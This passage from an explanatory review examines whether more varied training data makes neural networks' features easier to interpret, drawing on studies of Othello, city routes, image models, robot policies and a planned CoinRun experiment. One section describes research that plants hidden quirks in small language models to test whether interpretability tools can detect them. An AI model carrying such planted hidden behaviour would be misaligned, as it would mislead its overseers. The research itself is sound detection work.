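Suppose each enemy in a game has a speed and a strength, and a network must use noisy observations of an enemy to answer several yes-or-no questions. Each question has its own straight line on a chart of speed against strength, and the answer depends on which side of the line the enemy is on. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* that a network that answers enough of these questions with the correct probabilities must represent both speed and strength.

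The proof uses the fact that a probability reveals a distance. An enemy far from the line gets a confident answer, and one near the line gets an answer close to 50%. In symbols, the probability of "yes" to question *i* is

$$\hat y_i=\Phi\left(\frac{c_i\cdot\mu-b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where *μ* is the best estimate of the enemy's speed and strength, *c<sub>i</sub>* is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the line, and *b<sub>i</sub>* sets the line's position. The noise has size *σ*, *t* is the number of observations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

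Suppose *σ*/√*t* = 0.1 and the network predicts whether speed is above zero and whether 0.6 × speed + 0.8 × strength is above zero. If it gives "yes" a probability of 97.7% both times, the enemy is two standard errors, or 0.2, from each line. Its speed is therefore 0.2, and solving 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × strength = 0.2 gives a strength of 0.1.

In the example, one question would leave many combinations of speed and strength possible, so the theorem requires at least as many tasks as underlying quantities. The tasks must also differ enough, since two parallel lines would give the same measurement twice. The observations must be noisy, because without noise the network could answer every question with certainty, and its answers would contain no information about distances.

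If the network's output function is a common sigmoid, a linear probe can extract the quantities from the activations just before it. When there are many more tasks than quantities and the lines are chosen randomly, the directions for speed and strength also become perpendicular. The same arrangement helps a classifier with new combinations of colour and shape.

Experiments with two quantities agreed with the theory. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a state from one observation to the next, and fitted a linear probe using three quarters of the chart. On the remaining quarter, the probe's median *R*² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a probe fitted on the whole chart. The number of tasks needed grew only in proportion to the number of quantities. Transformers did well once they had as many tasks as quantities, while recurrent networks often needed more. Extra noise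 in training could replace some of the tasks, and with enough noise, three tasks worked as well as twelve.

Vafidis and colleagues built on Johnston and Fusi's *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), which found similar representations in networks that process each input in a single pass. Those networks had no noise, so networks can form linear representations without it, even though the theorem's guarantee requires it.

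For a game designer, the most restrictive condition may be that all the tasks must constrain the same representation at once. Vafidis and colleagues argue that this is why networks that do one task at a time, depending on the context, usually fail to separate the quantities. An agent that can recognize levels where it only has to collect keys can ignore the coin in those levels. Training it to predict several things about every screen, such as the distance to the coin and the number of keys left, would come closer to what the theorem assumes.

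The theorem covers only the state that directly produces the answers, not earlier layers. It also does not guarantee readable channels, and in both the recurrent networks and the transformers, single units responded to mixtures of the two quantities.

### The same rules with more varied moves

A training set can also vary in what happens under a single set of rules. Othello is a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs that they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one eight-layer transformer on championship games and another on random legal games. Each learned to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves and never received the board itself. The researchers then trained small nonlinear probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with these error rates:

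| Training games | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 25.5% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 26.4% |
| Championship | 12.8% | 9.4% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Random legal | 11.3% | 3.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

The two trained networks were almost equal in the first layer, but by layer 7 they differed by nearly 10 points. We would expect this pattern if variety mainly improved later layers. In the small mathematical worlds, by contrast, several layers improved together. The network also used the information, since its predicted moves changed to suit the new board when Li and colleagues edited its activations so that the probe decoded a different disc on one square.

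Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20% at every layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that later researchers brought the error rate below 10% by labelling discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network predicts moves for both players, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move matters more than its colour. A late layer can therefore seem unreadable because researchers have probed for the wrong concepts.

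The difference may come from the quantity of training data rather than its variety, because the models trained on 20 million random games but only about 110,000 championship games. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on 20,000 games of each type. All seven predicted fewer illegal moves after training on championship games. GPT-2's predictions, for example, were illegal 17.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% after training on random games. But they tested each model on the type of game it was trained on, and championship games are probably easier to predict because good players avoid many legal moves. Nobody probed these models for the board, so the effect of variety on the layers still can't be separated from the effect of quantity.

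Routes through a city give a better comparison. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. The three training sets contained shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. They probed the last layer for the current intersection and tested the whole model in three ways. When two routes led to different situations, they took the continuations that were valid after only one route and measured how many the model also allowed after that route but not the other. When two routes led to the same situation, they checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. They also forced detours by replacing 10% of the model's turns with the valid turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

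| | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Network weights | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Last-layer probe accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Different situations told apart | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Same situation recognized | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes with detours | 6% | 4% | 100% |

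The amount of data and the network size differ here too, but they don't explain the results well. Between the first two columns, the data grew 14-fold and the network 17-fold, but the scores hardly changed. Between the last two, the network size stayed the same and the data grew less than threefold, yet most of the scores rose sharply. The random walks probably helped because they include turns that no sensible route would contain.

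The probe alone would have been misleading, because it found the right intersection over 90% of the time in all three models, including the two that nearly always failed after detours. Even the random-walk model was inconsistent. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map contained streets with impossible directions. They also applied their tests to the two Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed immediately when they forced unusual moves.

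These results suggest that a designer can improve late representations without changing any rules. A skilled agent tends to repeat a few good routes through each level, so starting some episodes in unusual places or forcing occasional random actions would add situations it normally avoids. No one has shown that this makes an agent's features more readable, but it takes much less work than writing new rules.

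Othello also complicates the prediction that fixed rules leave late layers unreadable, because its rules never change, yet the board is clearest in layer 7 of 8. The hypothesis could still account for this, since a board position is a matter of layout, and layout did vary. That explanation fits Sokoban less well. Its rules are also fixed, but Taufeeque and colleagues found single channels that predict the agent's next move, which is closer to a plan than to a layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the Othello network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. A game whose rules require the network to track something definite may produce readable late features even if those rules never vary.

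### Rules, levels and environments for language-model agents

Agents built on language models may need different kinds of variety from agents that learn from scratch. *Witness*, the puzzle study in which gains carried over to new layouts, trained a language model called Qwen3.8-27B on 22 games. In each, the agent draws a path across a grid and has to discover the hidden rules that make a path valid. In the four games that had a second set of levels, the average numbers of levels completed were:

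| Reinforcement learning | Familiar layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 steps | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 30 steps | 2.9 | 3.2 |

These results led the researchers to favour varied rules over varied levels, but they didn't test which kind of variety helps more. They never trained an agent on varied layouts or compared different numbers of rules. Four games are also a small sample, and in one of them performance on the familiar layouts fell during training.

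Training raised the score from 2.1 to 5.4 on 17 private games whose rules were absent from training. A score of 100 roughly means solving the first five levels as efficiently as people do. A smaller model, with 9 billion weights, didn't improve.

Some of the gain may come from the agent using rules better once it has them. Before reinforcement learning, giving the model a written description of the rules raised its score on eight other games from 8.0 to 10.1. After ten steps of training, giving it the description raised the score from 15.9 to 47.7. These scores measure the whole model's performance. To learn about its features, researchers could train a probe to identify the current rule from activations when the agent has read the description, then test the probe when the agent had to discover the rule itself.

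Adding more kinds of environment doesn't always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments for agents that work with images and text. When they increased the number of environment types but kept the total computation fixed, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell.

One reason seems to be that environments interfere with each other. Zhu and colleagues compared the training gradients of pairs of environments, meaning the directions in which each would change the model's weights. If *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are the two gradients, their measure of conflict is

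$$\max\big(0,\,-\cos(g_1,g_2)\big)$$

which is zero when the two directions agree or are unrelated, and 1 when they are exactly opposite. Conflicts were stronger when the agent received images than when it received the same environments as text. Training one model on a mixture of environments lowered performance by 10.7% with images and 1.3% with text, compared with training a separate model on each. Because the underlying tasks were the same, conflicting rules can't be the whole explanation.

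The researchers then chose environments that together required many different abilities, while avoiding near-duplicates and conflicts. This left 30 of the 200. They tested a model with 4 billion weights on environments that it hadn't trained on:

| Training environments | Success at single-turn tasks | Score on multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 chosen at random by category | 17.9 | 7.1 |
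| 30 chosen by the method | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 34 chosen without checking for conflicts | 18.5 | 6.8 |

The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of diversity. This matters for the hypothesis because a network trained on conflicting tasks might keep separate features for each, whereas one trained on compatible tasks might share general features that people could describe. This is only a guess, because Zhu and colleagues measured gradients and performance but didn't examine features.

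### Equal behaviour and unequal interpretability

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to treat better performance on new rules as a sign of clearer features. They trained small language models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military conversation. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then measured whether interpretability tools could reveal the quirk from the model's activations.

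The results varied widely among models that behaved alike. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its answers led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but 16.3% of the time for models that had learned a quirk by imitating another quirky model's outputs. Training on the same data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation.

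The quirk was generally harder to find in submarine models trained on newly generated text than in those trained on text adapted from existing datasets. The researchers kept the method and the strength of the quirk the same. This comparison varied the source of the data but didn't measure its diversity.

The researchers tested diversity more directly by mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, this made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and about as easy as before in four. They generally took the best score from two or three layers, so these results describe a whole model and can't show whether variety moves readable information to earlier or later layers. They also measured whether a tool could expose one planted habit, not whether people can describe a model's features in general.

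Any comparison of features between agents trained on fixed rules and agents trained on varied rules should therefore use agents that play equally well. Even then, a difference in features could come from how the new levels were made, so it would help to build the fixed-rule and varied-rule levels with the same generator.

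## Deciding how much variation is enough

A designer can enlarge a training set by adding more examples of the same kinds or by adding new kinds. Another 10,000 CoinRun levels from the same generator are more examples, while levels that separate the coin from the wall are a new kind. More examples can also add new kinds when the generator produces some kinds rarely. If one level in a thousand has two saws side by side, a training set of 100 levels will probably have no such level, while a set of 100,000 will have about 100.

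### When a network stores examples instead of features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied the effect of adding examples in a network small enough to draw. Each input *x* is a list of 10,000 numbers, which stand for features that might be present in an image. Each number has a 99.9% chance of being zero, so a typical example contains about ten features. The network compresses the list to two numbers, *h*, and then tries to rebuild it:

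$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\max(0,\;W^{\top}h+b)$$

*W* has one column per feature, which gives that feature's direction in the hidden layer, and *b* is a list of constants.

Two numbers are too few to hold 10,000 features but enough to hold a few examples. If five training examples have no features in common, the network can place them at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Multiplying one corner by each of the five gives 1 for itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two opposite corners. The constants cancel the 0.31, and the maximum with zero removes the negative values. This leaves only the right example, at 69% of its proper strength. Making the pentagon about 1.2 times as large corrects the strength, so the network rebuilds all five examples perfectly.

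The drawback is that all ten features in an example share one direction, because they only ever occurred together. If the features were objects in a game, someone inspecting that direction would find a coin, a saw, a cloud and seven other objects that happened to be on the same screen.

To measure how much of the hidden layer each example takes up, Henighan and colleagues calculate

$$D_i=\frac{(h_i\cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_j(h_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

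Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the pair of numbers into which the network compresses example *i*, and *j* runs over all the training examples. For the pentagon, the formula gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, which is two dimensions shared among five examples. In the experiments with small training sets, each of the *T* examples likewise had a share of 2/*T*. With large training sets, the network gave most of the space to five of the 10,000 features, again in a pentagon, and barely represented the rest. With training sets of intermediate size, Henighan and colleagues found neither pattern, and the error on new examples was higher than with smaller or larger sets.

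Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, looked for what sets the size of training set at which general features appear. Changing the penalty on large weights didn't move it. Changing how rare the features were did, and the switch came when each feature had occurred about ten times. For the original network, the arithmetic is:

| Training examples | Average occurrences of each feature | What the network stored |
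|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | Single examples |
| 1,000 | 1 | Neither pattern clearly |
| 10,000 | 10 | A few general features |

If each feature were ten times as rare, the switch would come at about 100,000 examples. By the same reasoning, a designer could count how often the rarest important object occurs instead of counting levels. But ten occurrences is not a reliable threshold. The rule fitted less well when the hidden layer had more dimensions, and the switch came at about 5,000 examples in the original experiments but 20,000 in Jermyn's. Nobody identified why they differed.

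Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a later correction by members of the same team, attributes the confusing middle zone to poor optimization. When they tried a range of learning rates, storing examples gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, or about 500 occurrences of each feature. Between 1,000 and 500,000 examples, the best networks gradually moved from storing single examples to storing clusters of similar ones. A network that trains more effectively may therefore keep memorizing on larger datasets. Clusters could also mislead a rater, because a group of memorized screens can have a sensible label, such as "coin next to a wall".

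Repetition in the training data also affects which features a network learns. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times, and the repeated example replaced one of the five general features. Repeating an example two or three times had no such effect. In a game, a level that the agent replays far more often than the others could have a similar effect.

There is little evidence that larger networks behave this way. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea that memorizing and generalizing circuits compete to a range of model sizes and amounts of data, but uses it to explain changes in performance. The CoinRun ratings stayed flat up to 1,000 levels and then rose, which fits the toy model, although performance on new levels never dipped.

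### Four hundred million images without a gain

More training data does not always make features more readable. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine image models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* and found that those trained on the most data did not have clearer features.

The researchers used a forced-choice test on single units, mostly channels. For each unit, people saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then saw two new images, one of each kind, and picked the one they thought activates the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks, with about 30 people judging each unit.

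People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014 with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt, with 89 million. Two of the newest designs scored lower than GoogLeNet. The researchers also compared a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs with versions trained on 400 million captioned images. Again they found no difference large enough to matter in practice, a threshold they had set at 10 percentage points. The study could have missed an effect of a few points.

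The average hides a possible difference between layers. For each network, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its score, which is positive if later layers are more readable:

| Network | About 1 million images | 400 million images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Vision transformer | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Only the correlations for 400 million images were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that large datasets may make later layers easier to read and early ones harder. The diversity hypothesis could explain the later layers, since 400 million images contain far more kinds of object and scene. It doesn't explain why early layers would become harder to read, because the larger dataset should have at least as many colours and textures.

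Scores also depended heavily on the difficulty of the test. In the standard version, the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. For ResNet-50 and its counterpart trained on captions, the researchers also tested less extreme images. About 13,000 ImageNet photographs activate a unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile does. Even this small change in the images made people much less accurate, and the units that were easiest in the standard test were not reliably easy in the harder one. The 80% therefore measures how well people understand a unit's strongest responses. Strongest responses were also an incomplete guide to the CoinRun feature, which fired on platforms although all its top examples contained saws.

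### Three objections and a flaw in the test

The networks trained on the larger datasets also had a different training objective. They learned to match images with captions, whereas the ImageNet networks learned to choose among 1,000 labels. If captions made units harder to read and variety made them easier, the two effects could cancel out. The objective could also explain the result for layers, because captions describe the kind of thing people name, and training on them could make late layers clearer regardless of the number of images.

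Single units may also be the wrong thing to test, since a clear feature can be a mixture of many channels. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used tests with people to compare single neurons with features from methods such as sparse autoencoders. It found that testing neurons can miss differences between models, because some models mix their features more than others, so the comparison is worth repeating with autoencoders.

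The third objection is that a million photographs may already be diverse enough. In CoinRun, ratings stopped rising at about 30,000 levels, so a comparison that started there would also have found no increase. This would reconcile the results with the hypothesis, but it assumes a threshold that nobody has measured for photographs. A better test would be to train one architecture with one objective on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million ImageNet photographs. A second test could keep the number of photographs fixed and vary the number of classes. None of the studies in this section ran either test.

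The test is also flawed because people can rule out the wrong answer by looking at the weakly activating examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which show almost nothing about what the unit detects. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

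Subtracting each model's baseline reverses one of the original comparisons. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 was 23 points above its baseline and the transformer 26. Nobody reports such baselines for the models trained on 400 million images, so the finding of no gain is less secure than it seems from the number of responses.

### An automated test on 835 models

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the people with a program that compares images. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a new image *q* and a set of examples *E*. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

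$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-))-(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-))\big]\Big)$$

where plus and minus signs mark strong and weak activation, *σ* turns any number into a probability, and *α* adjusts the program's confidence. The probability is high when each new image looks like the examples from its own end of the range. A unit's score is the average over 20 such choices.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with human results for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also picked out units that the program rated as especially easy or hard, and 236 new participants mostly agreed with its ratings.

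They then scored over 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The clearest units were about equally clear in every model, so the averages differed mostly because some models had more units that were nearly unreadable.

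Scores were high in the earliest layers, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and fell again in the last tenth. Wider layers scored higher, perhaps because they have enough channels for each feature to have its own.

Readability can change while the data stay the same. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 passes, its average readability score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, mainly because of the later layers, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to read. This is another reason to compare networks at several points in training.

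The program copies the forced-choice test, so it probably has the same problem with weakly activating examples. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses another measure and finds that smaller and less accurate convolutional models usually score as less interpretable. The negative correlation between interpretability and accuracy is therefore not settled for image models.

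### Repeating the comparison with sparse autoencoders

In the 2024 study, two kinds of sparse autoencoder gave no systematic improvement over the original units. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) found a clear improvement in models such as CLIP, using a benchmark based on a large user study. The autoencoder units more often responded to a single kind of thing, especially when the autoencoder was wide and allowed few active features. But this result is about a better way to divide up one model's activations, so it doesn't show that more training data helps.

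*Capability ≠ Interpretability* addresses that question more directly. Colin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the last layer of each of six vision transformers. Two were trained with labels, and four were foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections for many uses. The researchers replaced the forced choice with two tasks. In one, people clicked on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active. Guessing at random would score 50 out of 100. In the other, people described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar their descriptions were.

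| Model | Learned from | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is about the same size. This weakens two of the objections. Autoencoders did not reveal a hidden advantage for the models trained on more data, and captions can't fully explain the lower scores, because the DINO models were trained without them. However, unlike ViT-B, none of the four learned from labels, so the training objective and the amount of data still changed together. The autoencoders were also trained only on ImageNet photographs, so they may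 have missed features that the foundation models use for other images.

DINOv2 had the lowest location score but the highest confidence, so asking people whether a feature seems clear is a poor substitute for testing them.

Models scored higher on readability when their features were active in small, well-defined parts of an image. The correlation with the location score was 0.91, but across only six models. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. The 2023 study found no such reliable link among single units, so the effect may depend on the test or on using autoencoders. If the effect holds, changing the training objective could improve readability more than collecting more images.

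### A few different environments or many similar ones

For removing misleading cues, there is a theory of how variety and quantity trade off. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, consider data from several environments. Some properties of the input predict the answer in the same way everywhere, and others have a relationship with it that changes. They define *γ* as how far the average value of a misleading cue differs between environments. In one case they analyse, the number of examples needed from each environment follows

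$$n\;\propto\;\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

where |ℰ| is the number of environments, *d* is the number of dimensions in the input and *k* is how many of them are reliable.

Multiplying by the number of environments gives a total proportional to *k*(*d* − *k*)/*γ*². The number of environments cancels out, so splitting the same examples among more environments doesn't reduce the total, but making the environments twice as different cuts it to a quarter. For example, suppose a wall accompanies the coin in 95% of levels in one environment and 85% in another. Changing the second figure to 45% makes the difference five times as large, so the agent would need roughly one twenty-fifth as many levels.

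If *γ* is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the reliable properties. Consistent with this, Uselis and colleagues gained almost nothing when they quadrupled their images of perfectly correlated attributes.

A few environments are enough only if they vary every misleading cue. The average values in |ℰ| environments can differ in at most |ℰ| − 1 independent directions, so separating three independent cues takes at least four environments. A designer could use one standard environment and three others that change the background, the wall and the platform height, respectively. A hundred environments that differ only in their backgrounds would still leave the wall and platform height as misleading cues.

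The formula assumes linear relationships and normally distributed data. It also applies to methods that compare environments, whereas an ordinary agent usually trains on all its levels together, without labels showing which group each came from. Zhou and colleagues show that, under an unproven assumption about computational hardness, some problems have enough data for an exhaustive search to succeed, but no fast method can solve them. The theory covers whether a method can find the reliable properties, but it doesn't address whether people could read the resulting features.

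### Memorized and general features in robot policies

Robot policies give more direct evidence of what large networks store. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers and sorted the features into general ones, which respond to the same event in many episodes, and memorized ones, which respond to a particular episode or scene.

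One general feature activated 16 times while a robot moved eight bottles, each time as a bottle or the target plate came into view. A typical memorized feature appears in only a few episodes and stays active through most of each one.

To sort thousands of features automatically, the researchers labelled 30 by hand for each dataset and fitted a formula:

$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_1 o+\beta_2 c+\beta_3 a+\beta_4 r)$$

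Here *o* is how many times the feature switches on per episode, *c* is the share of episodes in which it appears, *a* is its typical peak strength, and *r* is the share of an episode that each activation lasts. The averages for *o*, *a* and *r* count only episodes where the feature is active.

| Model and training data | Features | General |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on DROID (1,545 tasks) | 6,649 | 10.8% |
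| π0.5 on LIBERO (130 tasks) | 7,175 | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA on part of LIBERO | 9,389 | 0.4% |

Most features were memorized in every case, which supports the toy model's claim that networks can store examples as features. The share of general features was about four times as high with DROID, the larger and more varied dataset. That share also depended on the layer. With DROID, it was 5% in one of the four layers studied and averaged 13% in the other three.

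Some of the difference could come from the sorting. Take a feature with *o* = 1.5, *c* = 0.4, *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2. The LIBERO formula gives it a 39% chance of being general:

$$-4.20+1.89(1.5)+1.80(0.4)+0.52(0.5)-0.36(0.2)=-0.46$$

The DROID formula gives the same feature 56%. Using separate formulas is reasonable, because a feature is less likely to appear in 40% of episodes when the episodes are more varied. But the two percentages are hard to compare, because they come from different formulas and each dataset had its own autoencoders.

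DROID has more data as well as more variety, so the comparison can't separate their effects. One way to separate them is to train two policies on 1,000 demonstrations each, one with ten demonstrations in each of 100 kitchens and the other with 100 in each of ten kitchens. The same design works for objects.

The most important result for the diversity hypothesis is that memorized features were often readable. Swann and colleagues randomly sampled 40 features from each dataset and judged 34 of the LIBERO features and 31 of the DROID features interpretable. The samples are too small to show that DROID's features were less readable, but there is no sign that they were more readable. "This particular kitchen" can be an accurate description of a feature, which contradicts the premise that a readable feature must be general.

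That test covered only what activates a feature, and general features may have an advantage in how they affect the robot. When the researchers strengthened a feature for lining up with an object, the robot hovered above the object without grasping it. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Memorized features had less consistent effects, sometimes pushing the arm in one direction and sometimes seeming to replay a recorded movement. But many features with clear descriptions, including general ones, had weak or unpredictable effects.

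Longer training on the same robot data made features less general, much as longer training made ResNet-50's units less readable. A method that protects the original vision-language model during training seemed to reverse this, although the change was small. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measurements to compare types of robot model and separates general features that describe the current situation from predictive ones. That distinction could help with plans, which the split between memorized and general features doesn't cover.

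A feature that occurs across many tasks isn't necessarily a good sign. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 attempts by OpenVLA at ten tasks and looked at the 30 attempts that activated each feature most. For one feature, 29 of the 30 ended in failure, and they came from four tasks. The feature was strongly active when the robot had almost stopped moving near the object it was supposed to pick up. A designer who measured progress by counting general features would include this one, even though it marks a way of getting stuck that the tasks share.

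## Planning and checking an environment: a worked example

Suppose a designer is making a platform game like CoinRun and wants to look inside the trained agent to check that it goes after coins. The plan below is an illustration. Nobody has run the experiment, and its error margins are calculations, not results. It has seven steps:

1. Name the property that people should be able to read, and the layer where they should find it.
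2. List everything in the environment that is constant, or correlated with something else.
3. Choose which factors to vary, and vary them independently.
4. Train several networks on each combination of settings.
5. Measure every layer in the same way.
6. Test the agents on changed inputs.
7. Revise the environment and repeat.

### Naming the property and listing what never changes

A testable target is "a feature in layer 2b responds to coins of any design, anywhere on the screen, and makes the agent more likely to move towards them". "The agent should be interpretable" is too vague to test. Layer 2b is a reasonable guess because raters found readable object detectors there in a five-layer network of this kind. With another architecture, the designer should first look through every layer of a trial network.

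The original CoinRun has many constants besides the positions of the start, the coin and the final wall. The character is always in the centre of the screen, so coins never appear in the left half. Enemies come in several designs, but all leave a white trail. An agent could rely on any of these regularities without the designer noticing.

Correlations are harder to spot, but a program can measure them. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), researchers let a random agent play 100,000 frames of Pong, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. When they hid the opponent from a trained agent, it could no longer return the ball. Maps of what mattered to the agent had not made this problem obvious, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. In CoinRun,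 a random agent would rarely get far from the start, so the designer should record a trained agent as well.

A large number of seeds doesn't guarantee varied levels. *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (Costales and Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a deliberately poor generator for a grid game, in which the sum of 24 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, sets the height of the goal. There are about 282 billion ways to choose the numbers, but if the three values are equally likely, over 95% of levels have the goal in the middle third of the range. To check for this in CoinRun, the designer could generate a few thousand levels and tally the saws, gap widths and platform heights.

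Adding levels can vary the layout and also weaken the correlation between layout and background. *Network Randomization* (2019) reports 34 backgrounds in CoinRun. With 100 levels, about three share each background, so the background almost identifies the level, whereas with 100,000 levels, about 2,900 share each one. To study layout alone, the designer should randomize the background in every episode.

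### Three factors and forty runs

The illustration varies three factors, each with two settings:

| Factor | Less varied | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts | 100 | 100,000 |
| Sprites | Fixed designs | Newly generated designs |
| Coin | At the end of the level | At a random reachable place |

This requires a generator with separate controls. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends combining procedural generation with factors that researchers set directly. One of its examples is Obstacle Tower, a 3D game that generates its own layouts but lets researchers control the visual features. In the planned environment, a seed would fix the layout, and separate settings would control the sprites and the coin. When the sprites or the coin's position are meant to vary, the game should choose them at random again in every episode. If the coin's position were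 chosen only once for each of the 100 layouts, the agent could memorize all 100 positions.

The three factors give eight combinations, or cells, so five training runs per cell makes 40 runs. Dai and colleagues trained the same number of robot agents, each taking about one day on a single graphics card. Training on CoinRun could take much longer. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on agents that ignore moved coins, used 200 million time steps per run, which would total 8 billion steps over 40 runs. The original interpreted agent was trained for 2 billion steps, which would bring the total to 80 billion.

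Every run should have the same number of time steps rather than the same number of episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends this because episodes can differ greatly in length. Agents trained with random coins would get less practice from the same number of episodes, because many of their episodes would end early.

Crossing the factors saves runs because all 40 help to measure each factor. Comparing each factor separately with a common baseline would take 80 runs for the same precision: 20 for the baseline and 20 for each change. A designer who only cares about the coin feature could leave out the generated sprites and train 20 agents.

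### How precise the ratings would be

Suppose people rate eight features per layer in each run as readable or not. A cell then has 40 ratings for each layer. If half of the features are readable, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{40}}\approx 0.079$$

or about 8 percentage points. To compare 100 layouts with 100,000, the designer can pool the four cells on each side, which gives 160 ratings per setting:

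$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{160}+\frac{0.25}{160}}\approx 0.056$$

This is about 5.6 points. Both figures assume that every rating is independent, which is unlikely. According to Patterson and colleagues, agents trained by the same algorithm differ because they start with different random weights and go through different experiences. Features from the same run share both, so if a network memorizes its levels, several of its features may respond to scenery.

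If *ρ* is the correlation between the ratings of two features from the same run, and *m* is the number of features rated per run, the standard errors grow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With eight features, this gives the following, in percentage points:

| Correlation *ρ* | Standard error, one cell | Standard error, comparing two settings | Difference the experiment would probably detect |
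|---|---|---|---|
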